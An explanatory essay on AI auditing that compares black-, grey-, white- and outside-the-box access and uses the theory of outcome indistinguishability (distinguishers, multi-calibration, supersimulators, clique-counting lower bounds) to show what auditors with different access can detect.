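# Black-box and white-box AI audits as tests by distinguishers with different access

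## Audits, kinds of access, and the idea of a distinguisher

In an AI audit, someone other than the team that built an AI system systematically checks it against stated criteria. The auditor may want to know whether a hiring tool scores men above equally qualified women, or whether a chatbot refuses to help with weapons as its developer promises. The developer has to give the auditor some access, and people disagree about how much the auditor needs for the verdict to mean anything. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, identify this as an open question in AI auditing. They explain that it is hard to answer because companies want to protect trade secrets, opening up models and data creates security and privacy risks, and auditors have limited money and expertise. Cen and Alur regard the ability to query the system as the minimum, while Casper, Ezell and colleagues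 (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that rigorous audits need more than that.

Theoretical computer science can make part of this dispute precise. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) treats the auditor as an algorithm that tries to tell a prediction program's simulated outcomes from real ones, and sorts such algorithms by how much access they have to the program. The theory covers only programs that output probabilities, a narrower set than the AI systems policymakers worry about, so its terms only partly match the everyday language of audits.

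### What an audit checks

Casper and colleagues define AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific desiderata, with the aim of identifying risks and improving transparency. This definition does not specify what access an auditor must have. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) separates two activities that an audit can combine. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means measuring or characterising a system or the organisation that runs it. The paper uses "frontier AI auditing" only for work that rests on deep and secure access to non-public information, which would exclude an outsider's check of a public chatbot through an ordinary account.

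Auditors also differ in their relation to the company. Cen and Alur call auditors internal if they come from within the organisation, external if the organisation hires them, and third-party if they are outsiders it does not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. Other writers use "third-party" for hired outsiders too.

Any auditor checks a claim against evidence. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) gives a simple example in which a developer claims that an image classifier keeps a required accuracy on noisy images, and the auditor adds that kind of noise to test images and measures the accuracy. Logs, documentation, monitoring data and development records can also be evidence. The auditor's access determines which of these they can obtain.

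### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues borrow the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from security and software testing, and add a fourth term, "outside-the-box". A language model that screens job applications can illustrate all four.

- **Black-box access** lets the auditor design inputs, submit them and analyse the outputs. The auditor could send the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name and compare the scores.
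- **Grey-box access** adds limited information about the inner workings. For a language model, this could be the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, from which the auditor could see that it came close to rejecting a candidate it accepted.
- **White-box access** opens the whole model: its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input), its gradients (how the output would shift after a small change), and the ability to fine-tune it, that is, to train it further. An auditor could fine-tune the model briefly to see whether a dormant harmful capability comes back.
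- **Outside-the-box access** gives information about how the developer built and deployed the system, such as source code, documentation, training data and the results of internal evaluations. An auditor reading the training data might find that it contains hardly any applications from women.

Black-, grey- and white-box access give an auditor progressively more options. In Casper and colleagues' table of auditing techniques, every technique open to a black-box auditor is also open to grey- and white-box auditors. Outside-the-box access is separate from this ordering, because someone with complete documentation but no way to query the model cannot run a test set, while someone with the weights may know nothing about the training data. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every component.

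Papers use the terms for kinds of access differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, which is about investigating incidents after the fact, Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) use "grey-box" for an investigator who has logs, prompts and records of the system's actions but cannot see the model's internals. Their "white-box" access includes the training data. Casper and colleagues would classify most of that material as outside-the-box. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) keep the usual three grades for access to the model itself but treat information about the model and the time available for the evaluation separately. They also count an auditor as black-box if the auditor can read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before its answer. "Code" also has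 more than one meaning. Casper and colleagues count source code as outside-the-box, whereas "code access" in the theory of Dwork and colleagues means the full description of the predictor, which for a neural network amounts to its architecture and weights. Readers therefore learn little from the label "grey-box audit" unless the report also lists what the auditor had access to.

In practice, external researchers often rely on black-box interaction with deployed systems, whereas a company's internal teams may see everything from the weights to the training pipeline, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). But outsiders often observe behaviour in real use that controlled testing misses. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators tend to get days rather than weeks with a model. They cite two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, which had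 less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

None of the four terms covers the weaker position of an auditor who receives a file of past cases and cannot submit new ones, since even black-box access includes the free choice of inputs. For example, Cen and Alur report that the rules under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, require auditors to use historical data and allow test data only where the historical data are too few for statistical significance. The theory of outcome indistinguishability has separate levels for an auditor with records and an auditor who can submit queries, and a higher level for an auditor with the code.

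### A judge and two sources

The theory's auditor is like the judge in the following game. A museum owns the genuine letters of a dead poet, and a forger has made an imitation set. An assistant tosses a coin to choose the set, draws one letter from it at random and hands it to a judge. The judge reads it and outputs 1 or 0. They play many rounds.

Suppose the judge outputs 1 on 70 percent of the genuine letters and on 40 percent of the forgeries. The difference, 0.3, is the judge's *advantage*. The judge is a *distinguisher*: in the formal theory, an algorithm that receives a sample from one of two sources and outputs 0 or 1. University of Toronto's *Lecture 4*, a set of lecture notes, defines the advantage of a distinguisher A in the standard way, as the absolute difference between two probabilities:

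advantage of A = | Pr(A outputs 1 on a sample from source X) − Pr(A outputs 1 on a sample from source Y) |

A judge who always outputs 1 has an advantage of 0, and so does one who tosses a coin. A judge who is always right has an advantage of 1. When each set is equally likely to be chosen, the success rate is one half plus half the advantage, so the judge with an advantage of 0.3 names the right source in 65 percent of rounds.

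Neither of the judge's outputs counts as a pass or a fail. If the judge swapped the labels and output 1 for suspected forgeries, the advantage would stay the same. Dwork and colleagues stress this point because it separates distinguishers from the tests in older work on forecasting, where a forecaster wants to pass and a higher chance of passing is always better. A forger facing a distinguisher wants it to output 1 exactly as often on the forgeries as on the real letters.

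How good the forgeries are depends on who is judging. A judge using only the naked eye may do no better than chance, while a chemist who analyses the ink is right every time. Another judge might be allowed to request a new letter, on a subject she chooses, from the source she is judging. The *distinguisher class* is the set of judges being considered, limited by how much computation they can perform and what they can access. Any claim that two sources are indistinguishable is relative to such a class. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) use the same idea to measure how far a forecaster's probabilities depart from what happens. They fix a family of distinguishers and take the largest advantage that any of them achieves. They trace the idea to the Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden human and a hidden machine and has to say which is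 which.

### A medical board and a survival program

Dwork and colleagues apply the game to predictions. In their example, a medical board audits a program that estimates each patient's chance of surviving five years under a given treatment. Such a program is a *predictor*, a function that takes a patient's record and returns a number between 0 and 1.

A forecast of 0.7 for one patient is hard to check, because she will live through those five years only once. If the records held only, say, an age band and a tumour type, the board could gather all patients with the same record and count the survivors. With a genome in the file, every patient is unique, so there is no such group to count. In the theory, the test is instead whether outcomes generated from the program's forecasts look like real outcomes.

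The theory calls the process that produces the actual outcomes *Nature*. This process may fix each patient's outcome in advance or leave some of it to chance. The theory assumes neither, and we could not tell which is true from observed outcomes alone.

The board then acts as the judge. Each file holds a real patient's record and an entry saying whether the patient survived. In files from Nature, the entry is what happened. In files from the predictor, a weighted coin flip determines the entry, so a patient with a forecast of 0.7 is marked "survived" with probability 0.7. The patients come from the same population, and only the source of the entry differs. The program satisfies *outcome indistinguishability* for a class of distinguishers, with tolerance ε, if no distinguisher in the class has an advantage greater than ε, the gap that the board agrees to ignore.

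Suppose 20 percent of the patients are over 75, 30 percent of those survive, and the program gives them an average survival forecast of 60 percent. One distinguisher outputs 1 when the file describes someone over 75 who survived, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 with probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 on real files and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 on simulated files, so its advantage is 0.06. The program fails at a tolerance of 0.05, but at 0.1 this distinguisher would not catch it, although the forecasts for the over-75s are thirty points too high on average. The advantage is small because the group is only a fifth of the patients. A board that cares about small groups has to set ε low enough to detect such errors. It also needs enough files to estimate these probabilities. From a thousand of each kind, it would expect about 60 outputs of 1 on the real files and about 120 on the simulated ones.

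The standard is faithfulness to Nature, which is different from fairness. Dwork and colleagues describe a distinguisher that compares the rates of good outcomes in two groups. If those rates differ greatly in Nature, the distinguisher can detect a program that gives both groups the same forecast, but a program that reproduces the inequality will pass. A board that wants to audit for equal treatment needs a different criterion.

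So far the board has seen only records and outcomes. It might also see the program's forecasts, run the program on patients the board makes up, or read the code. These four kinds of access are the theory's four levels.

### Refuting a claim and certifying it

Suppose the developer claims outcome indistinguishability for some class at a tolerance of 0.05. The test on patients over 75 has an advantage of 0.06, so if that test belongs to the class, the claim is false and the board can stop testing. Dwork and colleagues treat such a distinguisher as identifying a particular direction in which the predictor fails, and their method for building good predictors uses it to make the next correction.

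To certify the claim, the board has to rule out every such failure. The naive procedure, described in the same paper, is to estimate the advantage of each distinguisher in the class and approve the program only if none exceeds ε. Classes get large quickly. With thirty yes-or-no entries in each record, the board could define more than 200 trillion subgroups by fixing some entries and ignoring the rest, and each subgroup gives a test like the one for the over-75s.

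Here, a claim is refuted by a test that succeeds over many files, not by a single patient who dies after a forecast of 0.95. Whether a single case can refute a claim depends on the claim's form, as two of the requirements that Cen and Alur formalise show. The first caps the worst harm that a system does on any input in a given set. A single input above the cap refutes it, but to certify it an auditor must cover the whole set or rely on an assumption about the untested inputs. The second requires a tool to select two groups at nearly equal rates. One applicant can neither establish nor refute this, but a random sample can support or undermine the claim with a known risk of error. To *certify* is therefore to justify a stated claim with a stated error probability and under stated assumptions.

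Statistical tests have the same asymmetry. Cen and Alur describe an audit as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, the null hypothesis, and rejects it only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The test can never confirm the null hypothesis. If the auditor presumes that a hiring tool complies, failing to find a violation does not show that it complies, and the employer benefits from handing over as little data as possible. If the auditor presumes a violation, the employer has to supply enough evidence to reject that presumption, and a significant result supports compliance. Local Law 144 calls for statistically significant audits but does not specify which presumption applies.

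Tests of what general-purpose models can do run into the same difficulty. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) points out that a model that fails at a task may still have the underlying ability, because the prompt or the setting may not have brought it out. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) quotes the UK AI Security Institute as writing in 2024 that evaluations cannot currently "act as a 'certification' function" for safety. It also cites a researcher named Righetti, who is more relaxed and argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect. The two views are compatible, because "probably safe" is a weaker claim than a certificate. Righetti also argues that a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering biology questions is a long way from helping a novice make a weapon. Correct answers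 refute the claim that the model lacks biological knowledge, but not the claim that it couldn't help a novice make a weapon.

Forecasts can be badly wrong even when a certificate covers the whole class of distinguishers. Dwork and colleagues imagine a population in which every outcome is already determined, half one way and half the other, but no efficient observer can tell from the records who belongs to which half. In the medical board example, a program that forecasts a probability of one half for every patient would pass every efficient test comparing simulated outcomes with real ones, yet each forecast would be off by fifty percentage points.

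## Four levels of access in the theory of outcome indistinguishability

Dwork and colleagues write one definition of outcome indistinguishability and obtain the four levels of access by changing what the distinguisher receives.

In symbols, patient i is a record of d bits, p(i) is the program's forecast for that patient, and the outcome o is 1 if the patient survives five years and 0 otherwise. We can also write r(i) for the real probability that patient i survives, which nobody observes but which the proofs need. With the board's real and simulated files as before, outcome indistinguishability at tolerance ε requires every distinguisher A in the class to obey

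| Pr(A outputs 1 on a real file) − Pr(A outputs 1 on a simulated file) | ≤ ε

With *no access*, A receives only the pair (i, o). The board reads records with a survival entry and never sees a forecast. The name is slightly too strong, because the forecasts still affect the simulated entries.

With *sample access*, A also receives the forecast, so its input is (i, o, p(i)). Each file, real or simulated, now includes the program's prediction for that patient, much as it would in an archive of past cases from a deployed system. The board cannot request predictions for any other patients.

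With *oracle access*, the board can also run the program on any record. A member who opens the file of a 70-year-old smoker can submit the same record with the smoking removed and see how much the forecast changes. Policy documents call this black-box access. It gives the board more than sample access only because the board can choose its queries after opening the file.

*Code access* gives A the pair (i, o) and a complete description of the program as a string of n bits. The board can run the program from this description or study how it computes its forecasts.

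A board with more access can imitate one with less. A board that sees the forecast on a file can ignore it, and a board with oracle access can recover that forecast with a single query. A board with the code can answer its own queries if it has enough computing power to run the program.

The board wants to know whether the forecasts are right, and Dwork and colleagues consider a stricter test that checks this more directly than comparing outcomes does. It shows the judge a real outcome together with either the true probability r(i) or the forecast p(i). Suppose the judge outputs 0 with probability equal to the gap between the outcome and the number shown, and 1 otherwise. If every outcome is fixed in advance, she always outputs 1 when shown the true probabilities, but only half the time when shown forecasts of 0.5 for everyone. In such a population, any predictor that passes this test within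 ε has an average error of at most ε. Hardly any useful predictor could meet that standard, and nobody could run the test because nobody knows r(i).

The definition also assumes that the judge sees one file at a time, whereas a real board reads many, so small advantages per file can add up. Dwork and colleagues show that if no single-file distinguisher of a given size has an advantage above ε/m, then no distinguisher of that size reading m files has an advantage above ε. The proof starts with m real files and replaces them with simulated ones one at a time. If replacing them all changes the judge's output probability by ε, the average step changes it by ε/m. A judge with a single unknown file can use this difference by constructing the other files herself, if she has some real files and can run the program. If a board reads 100 files together and wants to keep the joint advantage below 0.05,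 it can rely on this result only if the tolerance per file is 0.0005.

### A program that passes until the board sees its forecasts

Suppose the program feeds each patient's hospital number into a scrambling function, which splits the patients into two halves. It forecasts 0.8 for one half and 0.2 for the other, but every patient's true chance of surviving is 0.5. The board's tests are too weak to undo the scrambling.

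With no access, the board finds nothing wrong. The simulated survival rate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, which matches the real rate. The rates also closely match in any group the board can pick out, such as women or smokers, because the scrambling divides each group about evenly, so the average forecast stays near 0.5.

If the files now show the forecasts, a distinguisher can output 1 when the forecast is 0.8 and the patient survived, or when the forecast is 0.2 and the patient died. On real files the outcome is independent of the forecast, so it outputs 1 half the time. On simulated files it outputs 1 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, so its advantage is 0.30. With a hundred files of each kind, the board would expect about 50 outputs of 1 on the real files and 80 on the simulated ones.

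A no-access board with unlimited computing power would also have caught the program, by testing every subset of patients until it found the half with forecasts of 0.8. Survivors from that half make up 25 percent of real files but 40 percent of simulated files. Dwork and colleagues show more generally that if the class contains a test for every subset, even no-access indistinguishability forces the forecasts to be close to Nature's probabilities. But most of those tests take far too much computation to run. A board that sees the printed forecast doesn't need to search, because it can tell from the forecast which half each patient belongs to.

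### Multi-accuracy and multi-calibration

In 2018, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced two algorithmic fairness conditions that capture the same contrast for a chosen collection of patient groups. A predictor is *multi-accurate* if its average forecast in each group is within a margin α of the group's actual survival rate. It is *multi-calibrated* if, in each group, about a fraction v of the patients with a forecast of v survive. The scrambling program is multi-accurate for every group the board can identify, but it is badly calibrated even across the whole population, since only half of the patients with a forecast of 0.8 survive.

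Dwork and colleagues prove that no-access indistinguishability corresponds to multi-accuracy and sample-access indistinguishability to multi-calibration. A no-access test can depend only on the record and the outcome. For any group, one such test outputs 1 when the patient belongs to the group and survived. Its advantage equals the error in the group's average forecast multiplied by the group's share of the population, so the thirty-point error on the over-75s, a fifth of the patients, gave an advantage of 0.06. Conversely, any deterministic no-access test defines two groups, the patients for whom it outputs 1 if the file shows survival and those for whom it does so if the file shows death. If the average forecast is right to within ε/2 in both groups, the test's advantage cannot exceed ε. A sample-access test can also depend on the forecast, so its groups are slices such as "over 75 with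 a forecast of 0.8". Multi-calibration means that the average forecast is right on all these slices.

The two conditions are equivalent only after the tolerances are adjusted, and the adjustment can be large. Suppose that the smallest group holds 20 percent of the patients, the program rounds its forecasts to ten values, and the board wants a margin α of 0.1. Indistinguishability at a tolerance of 0.02 guarantees multi-accuracy. For multi-calibration, the theorem requires a tolerance of 0.0002. The definition ignores slices that contain less than one percent of their group, but a slice just above that limit may hold only 0.2 percent of all patients, and a ten-point error there changes the test's output probability by 0.0002.

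### Building a predictor by auditing it

Dwork and colleagues use the distinguishers that catch a program to construct predictors at all four levels:

1. Start with a forecast of 1/2 for every patient.
2. Search the class for a distinguisher A with an advantage above ε. If there is none, stop.
3. For each patient i, let δ(i) be A's output if the file shows survival minus its output if the file shows death. For a deterministic A, this is 1, 0 or −1.
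4. Let Δ be the probability that A outputs 1 on a real file minus the probability that it outputs 1 on a simulated one, this time keeping the sign. Add (Δ/2) × δ(i) to each forecast, cut off anything below 0 or above 1, and go back to step 2.

The loop can start from any program, so we can run it on the scrambling program with ε = 0.1. The distinguisher outputs 1 on survivors with the high forecast and on deaths with the low one, so δ(i) is 1 in the first half and −1 in the second. Δ is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3. The correction lowers the forecast of 0.8 to 0.65 and raises 0.2 to 0.35. The test's advantage is now 0.15, so a second correction moves the forecasts to 0.575 and 0.425. The advantage is then 0.075, which is below the tolerance, so this test triggers no more corrections even though the forecasts are still 7.5 points off.

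To show that the loop always ends, Dwork and colleagues track the average squared error, that is, the average over patients of (r(i) − p(i))². Nobody can compute this number, but we can prove that it falls. Real and simulated files differ only in how often they show survival, which happens with probability r(i) in one case and p(i) in the other. It follows that

Δ = average of (r(i) − p(i)) × δ(i)

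Expanding the square shows that a correction reduces the squared error by at least Δ times this average, minus Δ²/4. Since the average is Δ, the reduction is at least Δ² − Δ²/4 = 3Δ²/4, which is more than 3ε²/4. Cutting off forecasts at 0 and 1 cannot increase the error, because r(i) lies between them. If all forecasts start at 1/2, the squared error starts at 1/4 or less, so the loop makes at most 1/(3ε²) corrections, or 33 for a tolerance of 0.1 and 133 for 0.05. Dwork and colleagues state the bound as O(1/ε²), which omits the constant factor.

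With oracle access or code access, the distinguishers consult the current version of the predictor, so the procedure is not circular even though the final predictor does not exist yet. The procedure stops if the current version passes. Otherwise, the correction still moves the forecasts closer to Nature's, and the number of rounds stays the same.

The search can take a lot of computation even when it needs few rounds. The board whose records have thirty yes-or-no entries has more than 200 trillion subgroup tests. The number of files it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of tests, so for a tolerance of 0.05 and a 5 percent chance of error it needs on the order of 14,000 files per round. But the board still has to run the tests, and at a million per second one exhaustive round would take about six and a half years. For an arbitrary class there is probably no general shortcut,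 because finding a violated condition is as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists believe to be intractable. For well-structured classes, a learning algorithm may be able to do the search.

*Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026) proposes a test along those lines. The auditor trains a distinguisher on held-out data and checks whether it can separate real outcomes from outcomes that the classifier generates. This avoids the enumeration, but a classifier that passes might still fail against a better distinguisher than the one the auditor managed to train.

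Whether a predictor passes also depends on what the records contain. If the hospital starts to record a new blood marker, a predictor that passed every test on the old records may fail on the new ones. Dwork and colleagues suggest resuming the loop from the existing predictor with a larger class of distinguishers. Each useful addition to the records has to reduce the squared error, so this can happen only a limited number of times.

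The construction covers yes-or-no outcomes. *Defensive Generation* (2026) extends the approach to outcomes that are numbers, categories or vectors by reducing the problem to a high-dimensional form of multi-calibration. Its procedure is efficient and works on data arriving over time.

### How large a predictor suffices

Dwork and colleagues measure the complexity of both distinguishers and predictors as the number of logic gates in a circuit that computes them. Their results give sizes at which a predictor that passes is sure to exist:

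| Access | Distinguishers in the class | Predictor size that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| No access, sample access | Circuits with at most s gates | O(s/ε²) |
| Oracle access | Circuits with at most s gates that query the predictor at most q times | s · q^O(1/ε²) |
| Code access | Circuits whose size is a fixed polynomial in the record length d and the description length n | d^(2^O(1/ε²)) |

These are upper bounds, so a much smaller predictor may exist in a particular case. For oracle access, however, Dwork and colleagues prove that some exponential growth in 1/ε is unavoidable, under plausible assumptions about which computations are hard. None of the bounds depends on how complicated Nature is.

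The differences come from what each correction adds to the circuit. Computing δ(i) takes two runs of the distinguisher, one for survival and one for death. Under sample access, this adds at most about 3s gates per round, so after 33 rounds the predictor is roughly 100 times the size of the distinguishers. Under oracle access, each run may contain q queries, and every query needs its own copy of the current predictor. The size then follows the rule

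new size ≤ 3s + (2q + 1) × old size

With ten queries, the circuit can grow by a factor of 21 each round, so after 33 rounds the bound is around 10^44 times s. Under code access, the distinguisher grows with the length of the predictor's description, so each round can raise the circuit's size to a power. After 33 rounds, the exponent on d in the bound is at least 2^33, or more than eight billion.

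For code access, the bound depends heavily on how much the auditor can do with the code. If the distinguishers' size grows only as about the square root of the description's length, a predictor of size O(s/ε⁴) is enough, which is close to the sample-access bound. If they have just enough computing power to run the program q times, the bound is similar to the oracle-access bound, with some extra factors. Only distinguishers that can run long computations on the code lead to the double exponential. This suggests that a regulator who receives a model's weights but lacks the capacity to study them does not hold the developer to a much higher standard.

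The bounds describe how large a program the developer might need to pass the auditor's tests. The tests themselves require little computation at every level. Since a predictor that passes exists at every level, even efficient inspection of the full code may fail to expose a program that is wrong about Nature, as Dwork and colleagues acknowledge.

### Supersimulators

In the code-access result, the distinguishers can be larger than the predictor they examine. Dwork and Tankala (2025) pointed out in *Supersimulators* that this has consequences well beyond auditing, which the original paper did not explore.

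In 2009, Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan proved the complexity-theoretic regularity lemma. It states that any function, however complicated, has a probabilistic imitation of size O(s/ε²) that no distinguisher of size s can tell from the original with an advantage above ε. This is the same guarantee as no-access indistinguishability. The imitation is somewhat larger than the distinguishers, and three published arguments indicated that it has to be.

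A *supersimulator* is an imitation of a function that distinguishers much larger than the imitation cannot tell from the original. Dwork and Tankala state that, for every function g on n-bit inputs, every power k and every tolerance ε, there is a size s and an imitation with at most s gates that no distinguisher with up to s^k gates can tell from g with an advantage above ε. This follows from indistinguishability under code access, because a distinguisher that receives the predictor's code may be polynomially larger than the predictor and can ignore the code.

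The three earlier arguments do not rule this out, because they address the stronger claim that such an imitation exists for every size s. In one of them, Trevisan and colleagues fix the size of the imitation and then choose a function slightly too complex for any circuit of that size to approximate, so a distinguisher that computes the function exposes the imitation. Dwork and Tankala fix the function first and then look for a size that works. This size may vary with the function but always stays below a limit that does not depend on it. We can picture a sequence of sizes, each a fixed power of the one before. If the larger distinguishers at the next size find a flaw in the imitation, correcting it reduces the squared error by at least a fixed amount. That can happen only a limited number of times, so at some step they find no flaw.

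For k = 100 and a tolerance of 0.1, Dwork and Tankala put the upper end of the range for s at n to the power 10^300. This is polynomial in n, as the theory requires, but no actual audit will involve programs of that size. The result still matters for auditing because it shows that, at least at a fixed tolerance, an auditor with a model's code and far more computing power than the model will not always detect that the model misrepresents reality.

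*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026) includes all of the earlier paper's results and applies supersimulators to a question close to the records-only audit. For example, a tool might accept or reject each applicant, and a tester might receive m randomly chosen applications with the tool's decisions, with no way to submit others. The tester wants to know whether the tool has some property. She should accept the tool with probability at least 2/3 if it has the property, and reject it with probability at least 2/3 if it differs from every tool with the property on more than a given share of inputs.

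Blais and Yoshida showed in 2019 which properties a tester can check with a fixed number of samples when computation is unlimited. These are essentially the properties that depend only on the tool's acceptance rates in each part of some fixed division of the inputs. That division could be so irregular that nobody could work out which part an applicant belongs to. Dwork and Tankala prove that if the tester's procedure is a small circuit, then a small circuit can also sort the applicants into the parts. Their proof replaces the tester with a simplified version, which must be indistinguishable from the original even to functions slightly more complex than the simplified version. They use a supersimulator because the 2009 lemma cannot guarantee this.

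So an efficient audit of a few random decisions can check acceptance rates in groups that a small program can identify, and essentially nothing else. The theorem assumes that applications are uniformly random strings of bits, although Dwork and Tankala extend it to some other distributions. The number of groups may also grow doubly exponentially with m, so for larger samples it can exceed the number of possible applications, and the theorem then gives the auditor no information.

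## Why an auditor who can query the system is stronger than one who reads its records

A small program can satisfy an auditor who only reads records, however complicated Nature is. If the auditor's tests have at most s gates, some predictor with O(s/ε²) gates passes all of them. Dwork and colleagues prove that this guarantee fails once the auditor can also run the program on records she chooses. They describe a population in which a fast auditor with queries catches any predictor that runs much faster than the best possible method of computing the outcomes. The proof assumes that certain computations are hard, which most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved.

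### Checking a hard answer by asking easier questions

Suppose a program forecasts whether the player to move in a chess position can force checkmate within ten moves. An auditor who can only recognise a mate in one cannot work out the answer herself, but she can check the program's answer if she can query it. For every possible move and every reply to it, perhaps 900 combinations, she asks the program whether the player can force mate within nine moves from the resulting position. If those answers are right, she can work out whether the player can force mate within ten, which is true if some move gets a "yes" for every reply. She can check the answers about nine moves by asking about eight, and continue down to mate in one, which she can recognise herself.

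Dwork and colleagues build a population with this structure. They divide the records into m equally common groups, numbered 1 to m. Each group j has a function f_j that takes longer to compute than the function for the group before it. The real outcome for a record x in group j is always f_j(x). The class contains one distinguisher for each group. Distinguisher j outputs 0 on every file from another group. On a file from group j, it queries the predictor about records in group j − 1, uses the answers to compute f_j(x), and outputs 1 if the outcome in the file matches. Distinguisher 1 computes f_1 without any queries.

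Suppose the ladder has six rungs, and the predictor is right on the lower five but forecasts 0.5 for every file on the sixth. Out of 600 real files, about 100 come from the sixth rung, and distinguisher 6 outputs 1 on all of them. Out of 600 simulated files, it outputs 1 on about 50, because half of the simulated outcomes on the sixth rung are wrong. Its advantage is 50/600, or about 0.08. If the predictor also fails on the fifth rung, distinguisher 6 gets unreliable answers and may miss the fault on the sixth, but distinguisher 5 will find the fault on the fifth. The auditor catches the predictor on the lowest rung where it fails, because the predictor's answers about the rung below are still correct.

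An auditor with sample access sees the same file and its forecast. But to check a sixth-rung outcome, she needs forecasts for particular fifth-rung records, and an archive of random cases will almost never contain them. Otherwise she has to compute f_6 herself, which takes too long.

### Counting cliques

The functions in the proof count cliques. A *k-clique* in a network of people is a group of k people who all know one another, so a 2-clique is a pair of acquaintances and a 3-clique is a triangle. We can count the k-cliques if we know how many (k − 1)-cliques there are among each person's acquaintances:

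number of k-cliques = (1/k) × sum over all people v of the number of (k − 1)-cliques among v's acquaintances

Adding person v to a (k − 1)-clique of v's acquaintances makes a k-clique. The sum counts each k-clique once for each of its k members, so we divide by k.

Four people who all know one another form four triangles, since leaving out any one person gives a triangle. Each person has three acquaintances, who form three pairs, so the formula gives (1/3) × (4 × 3) = 4. If two of the four, Ann and Dan, have never met, only two triangles remain. Ann and Dan then each have one pair of acquaintances who know each other. The other two people each have three pairs of acquaintances, but only two of those pairs know each other. The formula gives (1/3) × (1 + 1 + 2 + 2) = 2.

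To check a count of 10-cliques among N people, the auditor asks the predictor N questions about 9-cliques, one for each person's circle of acquaintances. Writing out the N smaller networks takes about N³ steps, whatever the clique size. Without the predictor, she could inspect every group of ten, but a network of 100 people contains about 17 trillion of them. If she applied the formula by herself, each of the 100 counts of 9-cliques would require 100 counts of 8-cliques, and so on, until she had 10^16 sets of pairs to count. Faster algorithms exist, but even for the best known ones, the power of N in the running time grows in proportion to the clique size.

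An outcome must be 0 or 1, whereas a clique count can be a large number. Dwork and colleagues therefore use a 1989 technique of Goldreich and Levin. Each record contains a network and a random string of bits. The string selects some of the binary digits of the network's clique count, and the outcome is 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1. For example, a count of 4 is 100 in binary, and the string 110 selects the first two digits, 1 and 0, so the outcome is 1.

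The auditor can recover the full count by asking about pairs of strings that differ in one place. For example, 110 and 111 differ only in whether they select the count's last binary digit. For a count of 4, both give the outcome 1, so the last digit is 0. If the outcomes had differed, it would be 1.

### When the predictor is only roughly right

So far we have assumed that the predictor is exactly right on the lower rungs, but outcome indistinguishability guarantees less. The predictor can forecast 0.9 where the outcome is always 1, and it can be completely wrong about some records. Rounding each forecast to 0 or 1 fixes the first problem. The second is more serious because the auditor might ask about exactly those records. For example, a chess program that misjudges only a few rare positions could still mislead the auditor if one of her 900 positions was among them.

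Goldreich and Rothblum showed in 2018 that an auditor can count the cliques in a particular network by asking the predictor about a small number of random networks and combining the answers. The result is correct with probability at least 2/3 if the predictor is wrong on clearly less than a quarter of random networks. By repeating the procedure and taking the majority answer, she can find the correct count for any network, even if the predictor is wrong about some.

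The proof must also show that small errors do not build up from rung to rung. Dwork and colleagues set the tolerance ε at 1/(100m). Each rung holds 1/m of the files, so the distinguisher's rate of outputting 1 can differ by at most one percentage point within its own rung. Suppose the predictor passes and its rounded forecasts are right for at least 94 percent of the records on rung j − 1.

1. Distinguisher j can then work out f_j(x) correctly at least 99 percent of the time, so it outputs 1 on at least 99 percent of the real files from rung j.
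2. Because the predictor passes, the distinguisher also outputs 1 on at least 98 percent of the simulated files from rung j. This is possible only if fewer than 3 percent of the simulated outcomes there are wrong.
3. A forecast on the wrong side of one half produces a wrong outcome at least half the time. Fewer than 6 percent of the forecasts can therefore be on the wrong side, so the rounded forecasts are right for at least 94 percent of rung j as well.

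At the lowest level, where the distinguisher needs no help, the same reasoning gives an accuracy of 98 percent. The predictor must then be correct on at least 94 percent of the records at every level, including the top one. We could count the largest cliques in any network by querying the predictor on random networks, so it cannot run much faster than the best clique-counting algorithm.

A program that forecasts one half for everyone can pass every efficient test in some populations, but it fails on the bottom rung of the ladder. Once the developer corrects that rung, the auditor has what she needs to check the next one, and so on.

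### The two lower bounds

Dwork and colleagues use the ladder to prove two results, Theorem 5 and Theorem 6, which start from different assumptions.

Theorem 5 assumes that, for some constant α > 0, no randomised algorithm can count the k-cliques among N people in fewer than about N^(αk) steps. Dwork and colleagues cite work showing that an algorithm whose exponent grew more slowly than k would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that finding a solution to certain logical formulas takes exponential time.

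Theorem 6 assumes that two classes of yes-or-no problems, BPP and PSPACE, are different. BPP contains the problems that a program can solve in polynomial time if it may toss coins and occasionally err. Polynomial time means that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. This assumption is milder than Theorem 5's, because if the two classes were equal, a single polynomial-time algorithm could count cliques of every size, and the power of N would not grow with k. The rungs come from a problem of Trevisan and Vadhan, which is among the hardest in PSPACE and has the same two useful properties as clique counting.

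| | Theorem 5 | Theorem 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | Counting k-cliques takes about N^(αk) steps | BPP ≠ PSPACE |
| Length of a record | About N² bits | d bits |
| Distinguishers | k of them, each taking about N³ steps and making about N queries | A polynomial number in d, each running in polynomial time |
| Tolerance ε | 1/(100k) | One over a polynomial in d |
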